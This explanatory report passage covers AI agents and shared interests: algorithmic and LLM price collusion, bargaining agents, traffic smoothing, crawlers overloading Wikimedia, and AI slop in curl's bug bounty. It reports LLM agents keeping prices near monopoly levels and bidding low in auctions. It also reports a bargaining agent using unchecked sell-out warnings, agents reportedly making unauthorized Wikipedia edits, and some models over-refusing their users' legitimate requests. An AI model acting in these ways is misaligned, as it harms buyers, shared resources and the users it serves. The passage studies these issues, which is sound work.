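Suppose two sellers each pay 4 for a unit of some good. Each of 100 buyers wants one unit and values it at 10. Each seller can charge 8 or 9, and buyers go to the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Prices | First seller earns | Second seller earns | Sellers' total | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 9 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 100 |
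| First charges 8, second charges 9 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Both charge 8 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 9 is the cooperative choice. If both charge 9, their total rises by 100 and the buyers lose 100. A score based on the sellers' returns would omit the buyers' loss, just as the focal score in Melting Pot omitted the harm that focal agents did to strangers. The combined total for buyers and sellers wouldn't show the loss either, because it is 600 in every row. In most real markets, a higher price would also deter some buyers, so the total would fall.

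If the sellers meet only once, each does better by charging 8. If they meet repeatedly, they can punish undercutting with a price war. An undercutter gains 150 in the round before its rival reacts, then loses 50 in every round that both charge 8. A three-round war therefore cancels the gain, provided the sellers value later profits as much as earlier ones. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that when software quickly detects and answers a price cut, the undercutter has little time to profit from it.

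### Learning programs as sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested two learning programs in a simulated market. In each period, each program simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the previous pair of prices. The programs learned by trial and error, like the learning agents in Clean Up. A formula simulated the buyers. Lower prices attracted more of them, but some preferred the more expensive product and some bought nothing. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

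The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers achieved:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller once behaviour has settled, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if a single owner set both prices. Δ is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, Δ averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions.

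To check whether the high prices simply meant that the programs had failed to learn, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that cut its price first ended up worse off. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits, so the high prices depended on the threat of retaliation.

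The programs learned slowly, taking between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle. A shop that changed its price ten times a day would need more than a century to get through 400,000. Profits started to rise much earlier, though, and a company could train its software in simulation before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell at first to about 0.2, because the programs had adapted to one particular rival, like the agents that cooperated only with their training partners. They adapted to the new rival in less than a tenth of the original time, but ended up with somewhat lower profits.

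### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was also a language model.

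They ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The "profit prompt" repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the "sales prompt" pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. Agents with the profit prompt also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the sales prompt gave no new information.

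In a February 2026 repeat with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The profits Fish and colleagues report for these runs correspond to a Δ of 0.43, about half the figure for the learning programs.

Fear of price wars contributed to the price increase. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. Both changes were small compared with the 0.45 gap between competitive and monopoly prices, so a single sentence accounts for little of the increase.

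Evidence of retaliation is weaker here than for the learning programs. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period. When sellers with different prompts competed, the one with the sales prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. An agent that keeps its price high out of caution can lose business to one that doesn't, much as unconditional cooperators lose out to free riders.

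Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions, where it hurts the seller. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both. In a single auction, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value as profit, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6 percent.

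### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in a study also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect among real sellers. German petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit in real time, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

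The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, list four signs:

- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of the station's response to rivals' price changes
- its response to changes in the price of crude oil
- its response to changes in the local weather.

For each sign, the researchers found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if the changes in at least two signs came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

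Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help its stations buy software, but it is unlikely to base that decision on conditions at one station.

By this method, adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15 percent on average. Stations with no local competitor had no such increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent relative to areas where none did. The 2021 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* put a 38 percent rise in margins at 3.2 cents per litre.

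Better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs, rather than weaker competition, might have raised the margins, but they should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations that adopted alone. A brand might also have changed its pricing policy when it bought the software, but that would not easily explain why margins depended on whether neighbouring stations had adopted too.

A common supplier is harder to rule out as an explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same program, it may have coordinated their prices directly, without separate programs learning to avoid a price war. The researchers could not see which program each station used. Prices can also rise without collusion when firms compete through algorithms, according to theoretical work cited in the 2021 version.

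Two findings from that version fit the simulations better. Margins began to rise only about a year after every station in an area had adopted the software, which suggests that the software needed time to learn. When two neighbouring stations had both adopted it, they became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. The method explains some of this, because fast responses to rivals were one of the signs used to identify adopters. But speed alone would not explain why stations responded differently to cuts and increases.

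The study is good evidence that competition weakened where all the stations automated their pricing, but it does not establish how. If the software learned to avoid undercutting, it learned far faster than the programs in the simulation. German petrol is an unusually easy market to monitor, because stations can see one another's prices immediately and Shell had a price-matching policy from 2015. The effect might be smaller where prices are private.

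### Agents that trade for people

A pricing agent sets a price for everybody, whereas other agents bargain with one person or agent at a time. Much of the research on bargaining agents uses simulated trades. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models haggle over real consumer products, but no products are sold. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates supply-chain bargaining with private information and compares the agents' deals with those that game theory predicts. Researchers can calculate each side's gains in these experiments because they set the value of a deal themselves. In real trades, they have to rely on prices and on what people say about their deals.

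Agents can also make the people they represent easier to exploit. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit biases in AI shopping agents. Both gained at the shoppers' expense without agreeing to work together.

Alibaba has tried a bargaining agent with real sellers. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, report that thousands of people used it on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The performance figures do not come from recorded sales, however. GPT-4o judged whether conversations ended in a deal, and put the success rate at 69 percent for the full system and 55 percent for a plain language model. The agreed price was on average 15 percent of the way from the seller's lowest acceptable price to the asking price, compared with 5 percent for the plain model. (The paper describes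 a higher percentage as better for the buyer, but under its formula the seller gets more.)

The agent's persuasion methods could harm buyers in ways these figures don't measure. For each reply, the system picks a tactic at random from a list. One tactic is to warn that the item may sell out soon or that its price may rise, and the paper describes no check that the warning is true. The agent may have completed more deals by helping both sides agree or by pressing some buyers into purchases they later regretted.

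In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods and money on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents negotiated for a week in December 2025 without consulting anyone and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then handed over the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, but participants rated the deals as fair on average.

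Everyone in that market had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent. In two parallel markets, whose deals nobody carried out, Anthropic gave each person an even chance of having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When the same items were compared across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

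The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Satisfaction surveys may therefore miss the harm done by unequal agents. The trial provides little evidence about collusion, because people were mostly selling one-off belongings and had few direct competitors to collude with. They were also colleagues trading with money from their employer, so they had less reason than strangers to take advantage of one another.

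### What changes the game

Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of their simulated market at a time to see how well collusion held up:

| Market | Share of the possible collusive gain (Δ) |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Random changes in demand (moderate) | 80% |
| Random changes in demand (larger) | 70% |
| One seller's costs half the other's | 76% |
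| One seller's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

In the pricing example, the more sellers there are, the longer a price war must last to cancel the gain from undercutting. With n sellers, an undercutter gains 400 − 500/n before the others react, then loses 100/n in each round of the war. The war therefore has to last 4n − 5 rounds, which is 3 rounds for two sellers, 7 for three and 11 for four. In the simulation, larger groups also gave each program more to learn. When the researchers let three programs explore for longer, Δ rose to almost 75 percent.

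Entry and exit weakened collusion considerably. Punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable. The extra seller entered and left regardless of prices, whereas in a real market high margins would attract competitors. In the example, a third seller who also charged 9 would reduce each seller's profit to 167, less than the 200 that two sellers each earn at a price of 8. Competitors can open an online shop much faster than they can build a petrol station, so high prices may be harder to sustain online.

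When costs are unequal, the seller with lower costs gains more from undercutting. If its unit cost is 1 instead of 4, undercutting gains it 300 rather than 150, while a price war still costs it 50 per round, so the war has to last six rounds instead of three to cancel the gain. The learning programs handled unequal costs fairly well, but each seller's costs stayed constant.

In real markets, firms' costs change and their rivals can't see the changes, so a seller facing a price cut doesn't know whether its rival is undercutting it or has found a cheaper supplier. Retaliating against a rival whose costs have fallen may start a pointless price war, but ignoring the cut may encourage more undercutting. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting cost changes that affect only one firm, but they suggest that such changes could make collusion harder.

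Competition law can also change the payoffs. Each seller in the example gains 50 per round by keeping the price at 9, so an expected penalty above 50 per round would remove the incentive. But as Clark and Ershov explained in 2023, the law in most countries targets communication between competitors. Adopting pricing software independently would not normally break it. Shared software is easier to challenge. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, claiming that its rent-setting software let landlords coordinate.

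Companies may still have to answer for what their agents do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Asking a model whether it would help a user collude offers little protection, since GPT-4 replied that it would not.

Regulators can, however, test software in a simulated copy of the market, which they can't do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging programs that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. The choice of test rival would matter, because the programs that colluded with a familiar rival priced far more competitively when first paired with a new one. A regulator that tested a program only against unfamiliar rivals could therefore miss collusion between the sellers using it.

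## What happens when automated systems share roads, websites and other common resources?

Most of those harmed by overuse of a busy road or public website are users themselves, as in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, whereas sellers who keep their prices high harm customers outside the game. But real resources recover differently from a simulated river or orchard, and the power to keep others out varies. The table compares the two games with a highway near Nashville, the websites of the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit behind Wikipedia), the open-source software project curl, and a computing allowance shared by several agents.

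| Resource | What runs down | How it recovers | Who can see restraint | Who can exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Clean water | Players remove pollution | Players nearby | Any player, for 50 steps at a time |
| Commons Harvest | Apples | They regrow if others remain nearby | Players nearby | A guard, in the closed version |
| Highway | Smooth flow and gaps between cars | Flow returns when traffic thins | Drivers see a gap but not the reason for it | Nobody can reserve a gap |
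| Wikimedia's sites | Server capacity and people's time | Capacity frees up at once, but people may not return | Wikimedia, for bots it can identify | Wikimedia, for bots it can identify |
| curl | Maintainers' time and patience | Rest, or new maintainers | Nobody sees the reports people decide not to send | Maintainers, until a banned user opens a new account |
| Shared computing allowance | Requests or credits | A new allowance each minute or day | The owner, from usage logs | The owner |

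### Smoothing traffic on a Nashville highway

Dense traffic can form stop-and-go waves without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars further back come to a halt. A driver can damp the wave by leaving a large gap and using it to avoid braking.

Suppose a car alternates between 30 seconds at 10 metres per second and 30 seconds at 20. A car behind it that holds a steady 15 covers the same 900 metres each minute. The gap between them shrinks by 150 metres during the slow half and grows by 150 during the fast half, so the second car needs a gap of 150 metres when the slow half begins. The drivers behind it can then hold a steady speed too. But if each car that cuts in takes up 30 metres, five of them use up the whole gap, and the careful driver has to brake like everyone else.

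The smoother flow resembles the clean river in Clean Up, because drivers who benefit from it don't use it up. The gap is more like an apple left on the tree in Commons Harvest, because another driver can take it. The stakes are low, though, since reopening 30 metres at this speed delays the careful driver by 2 seconds, and steady driving also saves that driver fuel. Leaving a gap is therefore a social dilemma only if the lost time and annoyance outweigh the fuel savings.

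Carmakers have had little reason to build cars that make traffic as a whole more efficient. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that commercial cruise control focuses instead on safety and the driver's comfort.

In an earlier experiment on a ring road, where no one could cut in, Stern, Cui and colleagues damped a stop-and-go wave by controlling one car out of 22 (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 partly automated cars. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the consortium trained more than 150 drivers and sent them out on two fixed routes during five morning rush hours.

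The software controlled speed but not steering. A central program, the Speed Planner, used live traffic data and reports from the cars to set their target speeds. Software on each car then adjusted the car's speed based on the target and the vehicle in front. The cars did not communicate with one another.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained some of the on-board controllers by trial and error in a one-lane simulator. A lead car replayed a drive recorded on I-24. The learning car followed it, and behind the learning car were 24 simulated human drivers whose reactions made waves grow as they do in real traffic. The training recordings covered only 8.8 hours of driving.

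*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports simulated fuel savings of more than 15 percent on drives with many stop-and-go waves when one car in 25 was automated.

A one-lane simulator leaves out cutting in, the action that makes the highway a dilemma. Lichtlé and colleagues also tested their controllers with lane changes added and found that they still worked. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake an automated car that also responds to the vehicles behind it, but calls for much more research on lane changes and overtaking.

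Lee and colleagues describe several adjustments for the real road:

- The outside traffic data arrived about three minutes late and averaged all lanes over stretches of roughly half a mile. The Speed Planner had to estimate current conditions, partly from reports that the test cars sent every second.
- Nearly all the cars were Nissan Rogues, which did not accept commands from the researchers' software. The team built a circuit board that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons. On these cars, the controller could choose only the speed and gap settings, while on a few Toyotas it could set the acceleration directly.
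- The team compared controllers in simulated waves, bottlenecks and free-flowing traffic before the test. It could still switch controllers during the test week, using data less than 24 hours old.

The clearest measured effect came from a single automated car. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that during the morning rush hour on 16 November, the car dissipated a stop-and-go wave on a 9.33-kilometre stretch of the highway, judging by how much vehicles' speeds varied. This is good evidence that one car's restraint can help others even where drivers are free to cut in, though it was a single wave and might have died out anyway. Researchers had designed the car's controller from a mathematical model of traffic, so the result is not evidence for the learned controllers.

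Jang and colleagues discuss how the learned controllers smooth traffic, both in simulation and on the road. Fuel savings are harder to establish for the whole highway than in a simulator, because a simulator can replay the same drive with and without automated cars, while traffic on I-24 differs from one morning to the next.

The test is also weak evidence about self-interest. The researchers chose the software and recruited the drivers, so no car had an owner in a hurry. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* says that one equipped car could influence up to 20 cars around it. If so, most of the benefit would go to people other than the owner, and the owner might switch the feature off.

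### Crawlers and Wikimedia's servers

Copying a Wikipedia article leaves it intact for the next reader, so the text is a public good. The servers that deliver it are a common-pool resource, because each request uses capacity that other users need.

Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, have put heavy pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation's servers. The Foundation wrote in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that the bandwidth used for images and other media had grown by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025. It attributed most of the growth to programs collecting images for AI models.

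A crawler's request also tends to use more resources than a reader's. Readers mostly want popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near the readers. Crawlers also fetch pages that few people read, which have to come from the core data centres. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that bots account for 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic.

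In May 2026, the load contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search Wikimedia's database of facts. According to Wikimedia's incident report, as relayed in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

Wikimedia's engineers traced the outage to aggressive scrapers that had overloaded the database (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad*, 2026). The service's overload protection then made the problem worse by rejecting updates from the program that keeps the data current. The engineers limited the heaviest users on a Friday, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had identified those users from a sample of one in 128 requests across all Wikimedia projects, and the sample had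 missed a scraper. On Monday they found it in the full logs and applied a rule against it, and timeouts returned to their usual level.

In October, Wikimedia said that OpenAI's AI agents had sent millions of requests to its systems and hundreds of thousands of queries to a data service that was disrupted in May. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. Reuters' *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity.

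This incident is weaker evidence of free riding than it may seem. Scrapers overloaded the service, but a design flaw let the overload make its data stale, and OpenAI's share of the load is uncertain. The agents may also have had no sign that their queries were slowing the service for others, whereas agents in Commons Harvest can see the apples disappear.

High load doesn't always have an obvious source, either. During an earlier overload, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), engineers found no blatantly abusive traffic with their usual tools.

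Disguised bots are better evidence of deliberate free-riding. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) describes bots that pose as ordinary browsers and send their requests through home and mobile internet connections, to which other companies sell access. An operator that disguises its bots to get around a limit evidently knows the limit exists. It benefits from the shared resource and leaves Wikimedia's donors to pay for the servers.

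### Why human effort may not regrow

Server capacity becomes available again as soon as the requests stop, but the volunteers who write Wikipedia and the donors who pay for its servers are harder to replace. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic-language post on new trends in Wikipedia use, estimates that human page views over several months of 2025 were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributes the fall to social media and generative AI, including search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own text. It warns that fewer people may volunteer or donate as visits fall.

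If new editors come mainly from readers, a loss of readers could slow recruitment, much as overpicking slows regrowth in Commons Harvest. But the Foundation measured a fall in page views, not in volunteers. Its counts of human page views also depend on telling people from bots, and it revised them after finding that bots built to avoid detection accounted for much of an apparent surge in human visits in May and June 2025.

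Open-source maintainers face a more direct drain on their time. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In 2019 the project began paying rewards, called bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. By early 2026, it was receiving many plausible but worthless reports written by AI. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* cites Stenberg's count of seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year.

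A web server could easily handle twenty reports, but a person has to investigate each one. Stenberg wrote in a blog post, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, that the reports took a serious mental toll and sometimes a long time to debunk. Maintainers get new hours every day but may not want to keep spending them this way. If some quit, the reports fall on fewer people, who then have more reason to quit.

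Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The problem was that AI had made bad reports easy to write without making them equally easy to check.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let R be the reward, p the chance that maintainers accept a report, and c the cost of writing it. Someone who cares only about money sends a report if

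pR > c.

Suppose the reward is $500 and a careless report has a 1 percent chance of success. Sending one then earns $5 on average, which is poor pay for two hours of writing but good pay for two minutes with a language model. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend about 100 hours for every careless report that turns out to be right.

### Blocking, rate limits and charges

The curl project tried several remedies before it ended the bounty in January 2026. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first added a form that required people submitting reports to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed some in public, which helped but not enough. In its notice, in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI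 slop*, the project said that bounties had given people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

Removing the reward sets R to zero for careful and careless reporters alike. A refundable deposit would be more selective. If people lose a deposit of d when maintainers reject their report, they send it only if

pR − (1 − p)d > c.

With a $10 deposit, the careless report from the example now loses $4.90 on average before any writing costs. A careful report with a 50 percent chance of success is still worth $245. But a deposit may put off honest newcomers, and somebody has to collect and return the money.

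Wikimedia has more control, because every request passes through its own systems. In March 2026 it was blocking or slowing about 25 percent of all automated requests. Its position resembles that of an agent in the closed version of Commons Harvest, who can guard the entrance to a room of apples, except that Wikimedia has to let readers in and often can't tell them from bots. A limit on each internet address also does little against an operator with many addresses. If the limit is one request per second, 10,000 addresses can still make 10,000 requests per second.

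The Foundation encourages honesty by letting bot operators make more requests the better they identify themselves. On curl's form, by contrast, admitting to AI use brought only extra suspicion. Higher limits will not persuade every operator, because one that wants to make more requests than any limit allows still gains by hiding its identity.

Charging heavy users can make them help fund the resource they use. Clubic's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* reports that Wikimedia wants AI companies to pay for large-scale access through its Wikimedia Enterprise service, while the encyclopedia stays free to read. Companies get fresh, structured data and help cover the costs they cause. But a company will compare the price with the cost of scraping, so charges work best when blocking makes scraping difficult. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage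 and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) notes that Wikimedia also offers a dataset for training AI models, and that OpenAI was not one of its data partners.

### Shared computing quotas

Agents within one organisation often share an allowance of requests to a language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical team of agents with a fixed pool of credits that the organisation renews in full every day, however much the agents have used. An agent that takes more than its share can stop the others from working, as in the fishing game, but the damage lasts only until the next day.

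The best real example is a small case of overload. In April 2026, the developers of a scheduling system ran 11 agents at once through one network connection, with one key to Anthropic's models. *HiveMind* (2026) reports that three of the agents failed, two because their connections broke and one because of a server error. The failed agents wasted about 135,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). Nothing suggests that any agent was free riding by taking more than it needed at the others' expense.

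Agents can also waste a shared budget when no conflict of interest exists. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave each model six problems to solve alone with one budget. With moderate pressure on the budget and no tools, three of the six models planned its use so poorly that dividing it equally among the problems gave better results.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) does report conflict, but only in simulation. Groups of four GPT, Gemini or Grok agents drew on a shared energy reserve and were told to keep themselves running for as long as possible. All three kinds preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet their total demand, and overdrew it when it could not. Preserving the reserve in good conditions is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because the agents could meet their needs without exhausting it.

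An organisation that owns all the agents sharing a resource can deal with scarcity more easily than Wikimedia can. It knows which agent made each request and can give every agent a budget, put urgent work first and make the rest wait. The HiveMind scheduler does this with methods that operating systems have long used to divide a computer's processor and memory among programs. It works even if the agents don't cooperate, provided they have the same owner.

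## Why is it harder to align individual and collective interests outside a simulation?

The users of most roads, fisheries and websites have no common owner and pursue different goals, unlike agents that share one organisation's computing allowance. The methods that made agents cooperate in Clean Up and Commons Harvest relied on a designer who could see every agent's rewards, fix the list of players and change what each agent was trying to achieve. Nobody has all of these powers over the users of a real resource.

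### Which outcome is best for the group?

Adding up rewards is only one way to compare outcomes, though it seems natural in a simulator, which records them all in the same unit. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) defines three common measures. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off person, and Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs. Suppose four people can choose between an arrangement that gives three of them 10 each and the fourth nothing, and another that gives everyone 6. The first has higher utilitarian welfare, but the second has higher egalitarian and Nash welfare.

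| Payoffs | Total | Worst-off person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | 32 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 1,296 |

The first arrangement has a higher total than equal payoffs, but a lower product and a lower minimum payoff. The product and the minimum can also give different rankings. If the fourth person gets 2 instead of nothing, the product is higher than under equal payoffs, but the worst-off person still gets only a third as much.

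The total does not reflect how payoffs are distributed. The other two measures can depend heavily on one person. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a single person at zero brings both of them to zero, however well everyone else does. Minimising inequality alone does not solve the problem. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give an example in which two people can bear costs of 1 and 2 or costs of 3 each. Several standard inequality indices rank the second outcome higher, although both people are worse off.

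The rankings can also change with the units. Suppose the fourth person reports payoffs in units that make the numbers ten times as large. The payoffs 10, 10, 10, 2 become 10, 10, 10, 20, and the equal payoffs become 6, 6, 6, 60. Equal payoffs now have the higher total (78 against 50) but the lower minimum (6 against 10), so both rankings have reversed although nobody's situation has changed. The product still ranks the two outcomes in the same order, an advantage that *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) demonstrates in a game. But the product's ranking can change with each scale's zero point. Adding 10 to every payoff in the first and last rows of the table gives products of 80,000 and 65,536, which reverses their order.

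Simulated games avoid these problems by counting everything in apples, but people have no common scale for comparing a lost half-hour with a dry field. According to Hall and colleagues, the choice of measure depends on how far people's gains can be compared and which principles the choice should satisfy. One possible principle is that everyone has equal standing, but this may be wrong if some users, such as hospitals, have priority.

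Asking people to choose between outcomes supplies only some of the missing information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the first response has the higher product of individual values. A vote between them would tie, even if the second response were worth 100 to its supporters. Richer questions, such as which of three options is best, can reveal more about how strongly people prefer an option.

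Hall and colleagues show how the choice of measure affects the ordinary engineering problem of deciding whose solar power to turn away when the grid is full. Suppose three households could supply 10, 6 and 2 units, but their shared line can carry only 12. A rule that minimises the total power lost accepts any split that fills the line. A rule that keeps the largest cut as small as possible takes 2 units from each household, so they supply 8, 4 and 0, and the smallest household is shut out. A rule that maximises the product of what they supply gives 5, 5 and 2, so the largest household supplies only half of what it could.

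### Who counts as part of the group?

If the fourth person in the earlier example isn't counted, the arrangement that gives that person nothing scores higher on all three measures. The total for the other three is 30 rather than 18, the minimum is 10 rather than 6, and the product is 1,000 rather than 216. Who is counted can therefore matter more than which measure is used, as it does when sellers keep prices high at the expense of buyers.

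The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she explains that clear boundaries help people cooperate because people then know who else has agreed to limit their use. Without boundaries, outsiders can take what the group has saved.

Membership can be partial. Many African herding communities have priority on their home territory but let other groups graze there in some seasons, and may rely on those groups' land in a drought. Boundaries that outsiders draw may have little effect. Ostrom cites a survey of a farming community beside the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, which found that almost 80 percent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries.

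Software agents add the problem of whether to divide a resource by agent or by owner. Suppose three companies share 120 requests per minute, divided equally among agents. With one agent each, every company gets 40. If one company starts running ten agents, each of the twelve agents gets 10 requests, so that company gets 100. A limit per company would prevent this, but the operator of the resource may not know who owns each agent, just as Wikimedia can't always identify crawlers.

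### Spending someone else's money

An agent that cleans the river in a simulation gives up its own apples, but a deployed agent that does something similar gives up its user's time or money. In the token game with four players and a return of 0.4 to each player per token, each token an agent contributes leaves its user 0.6 tokens worse off and gives the other three people a total of 1.2. If the Claude agent that kept cleaning while its teammates ate had been working for a company, the company would have borne the loss.

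*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to their users, based on the law that governs people who act for others. Under that law, a representative owes a duty of loyalty to the person they represent, who should receive all the benefits of the representative's work. By this standard, a shopping agent can harm its user even if it buys the right item within the budget, because it may have passed up a better deal to benefit somebody else. Loyalty also matters for a practical reason, which is that people are unlikely to let an agent bargain for them if it might give their money away.

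Representing a user loyally is hard for an agent even when the user's interests don't conflict with society's. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that acted for a user in dealings with someone whose interests differed from the user's. In one example, a buyer presses an agent to reveal the lowest price its user would accept for a car. Agents failed if they revealed secrets, gave way under pressure or refused their own user's legitimate requests.

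Nine models each failed in at most 19.5 percent of cases, while three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing too much. Those three refused legitimate requests in 67 percent of conversations and leaked secrets in 3 percent, while the other nine refused legitimate requests in 14 percent and leaked secrets in 12 percent. Extra instructions and training reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills. The test covers six kinds of failure, and none of them is deceiving or overcharging the other side. It therefore measures how well an agent serves its user, but not whether the agent's loyalty has acceptable limits.

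The most widely accepted limit on an agent's loyalty is the law. *AI Agents and the Law* makes an exception for illegal acts, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for "law-following" agents that would refuse illegal orders from their principals. But free riding is often legal, so an agent could obey every law and still help ruin a shared resource.

In the token game, if all four users have completely loyal agents that keep their tokens, each user ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would get if every agent contributed. All four would gain from a rule that made every agent contribute. But if only one company made its agents contribute, its customers might end up with 8 tokens each and would have good reason to switch to another company. Limits on loyalty are therefore easier to defend if they apply to everyone. Another option is to change the incentives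 so that a loyal agent would cooperate.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

CoopEval compares four such changes, and its public goods game shows how each one works. Each of three players has one unit to keep or contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally among all three. Everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free rider earns 2, while the other two earn 1 each.

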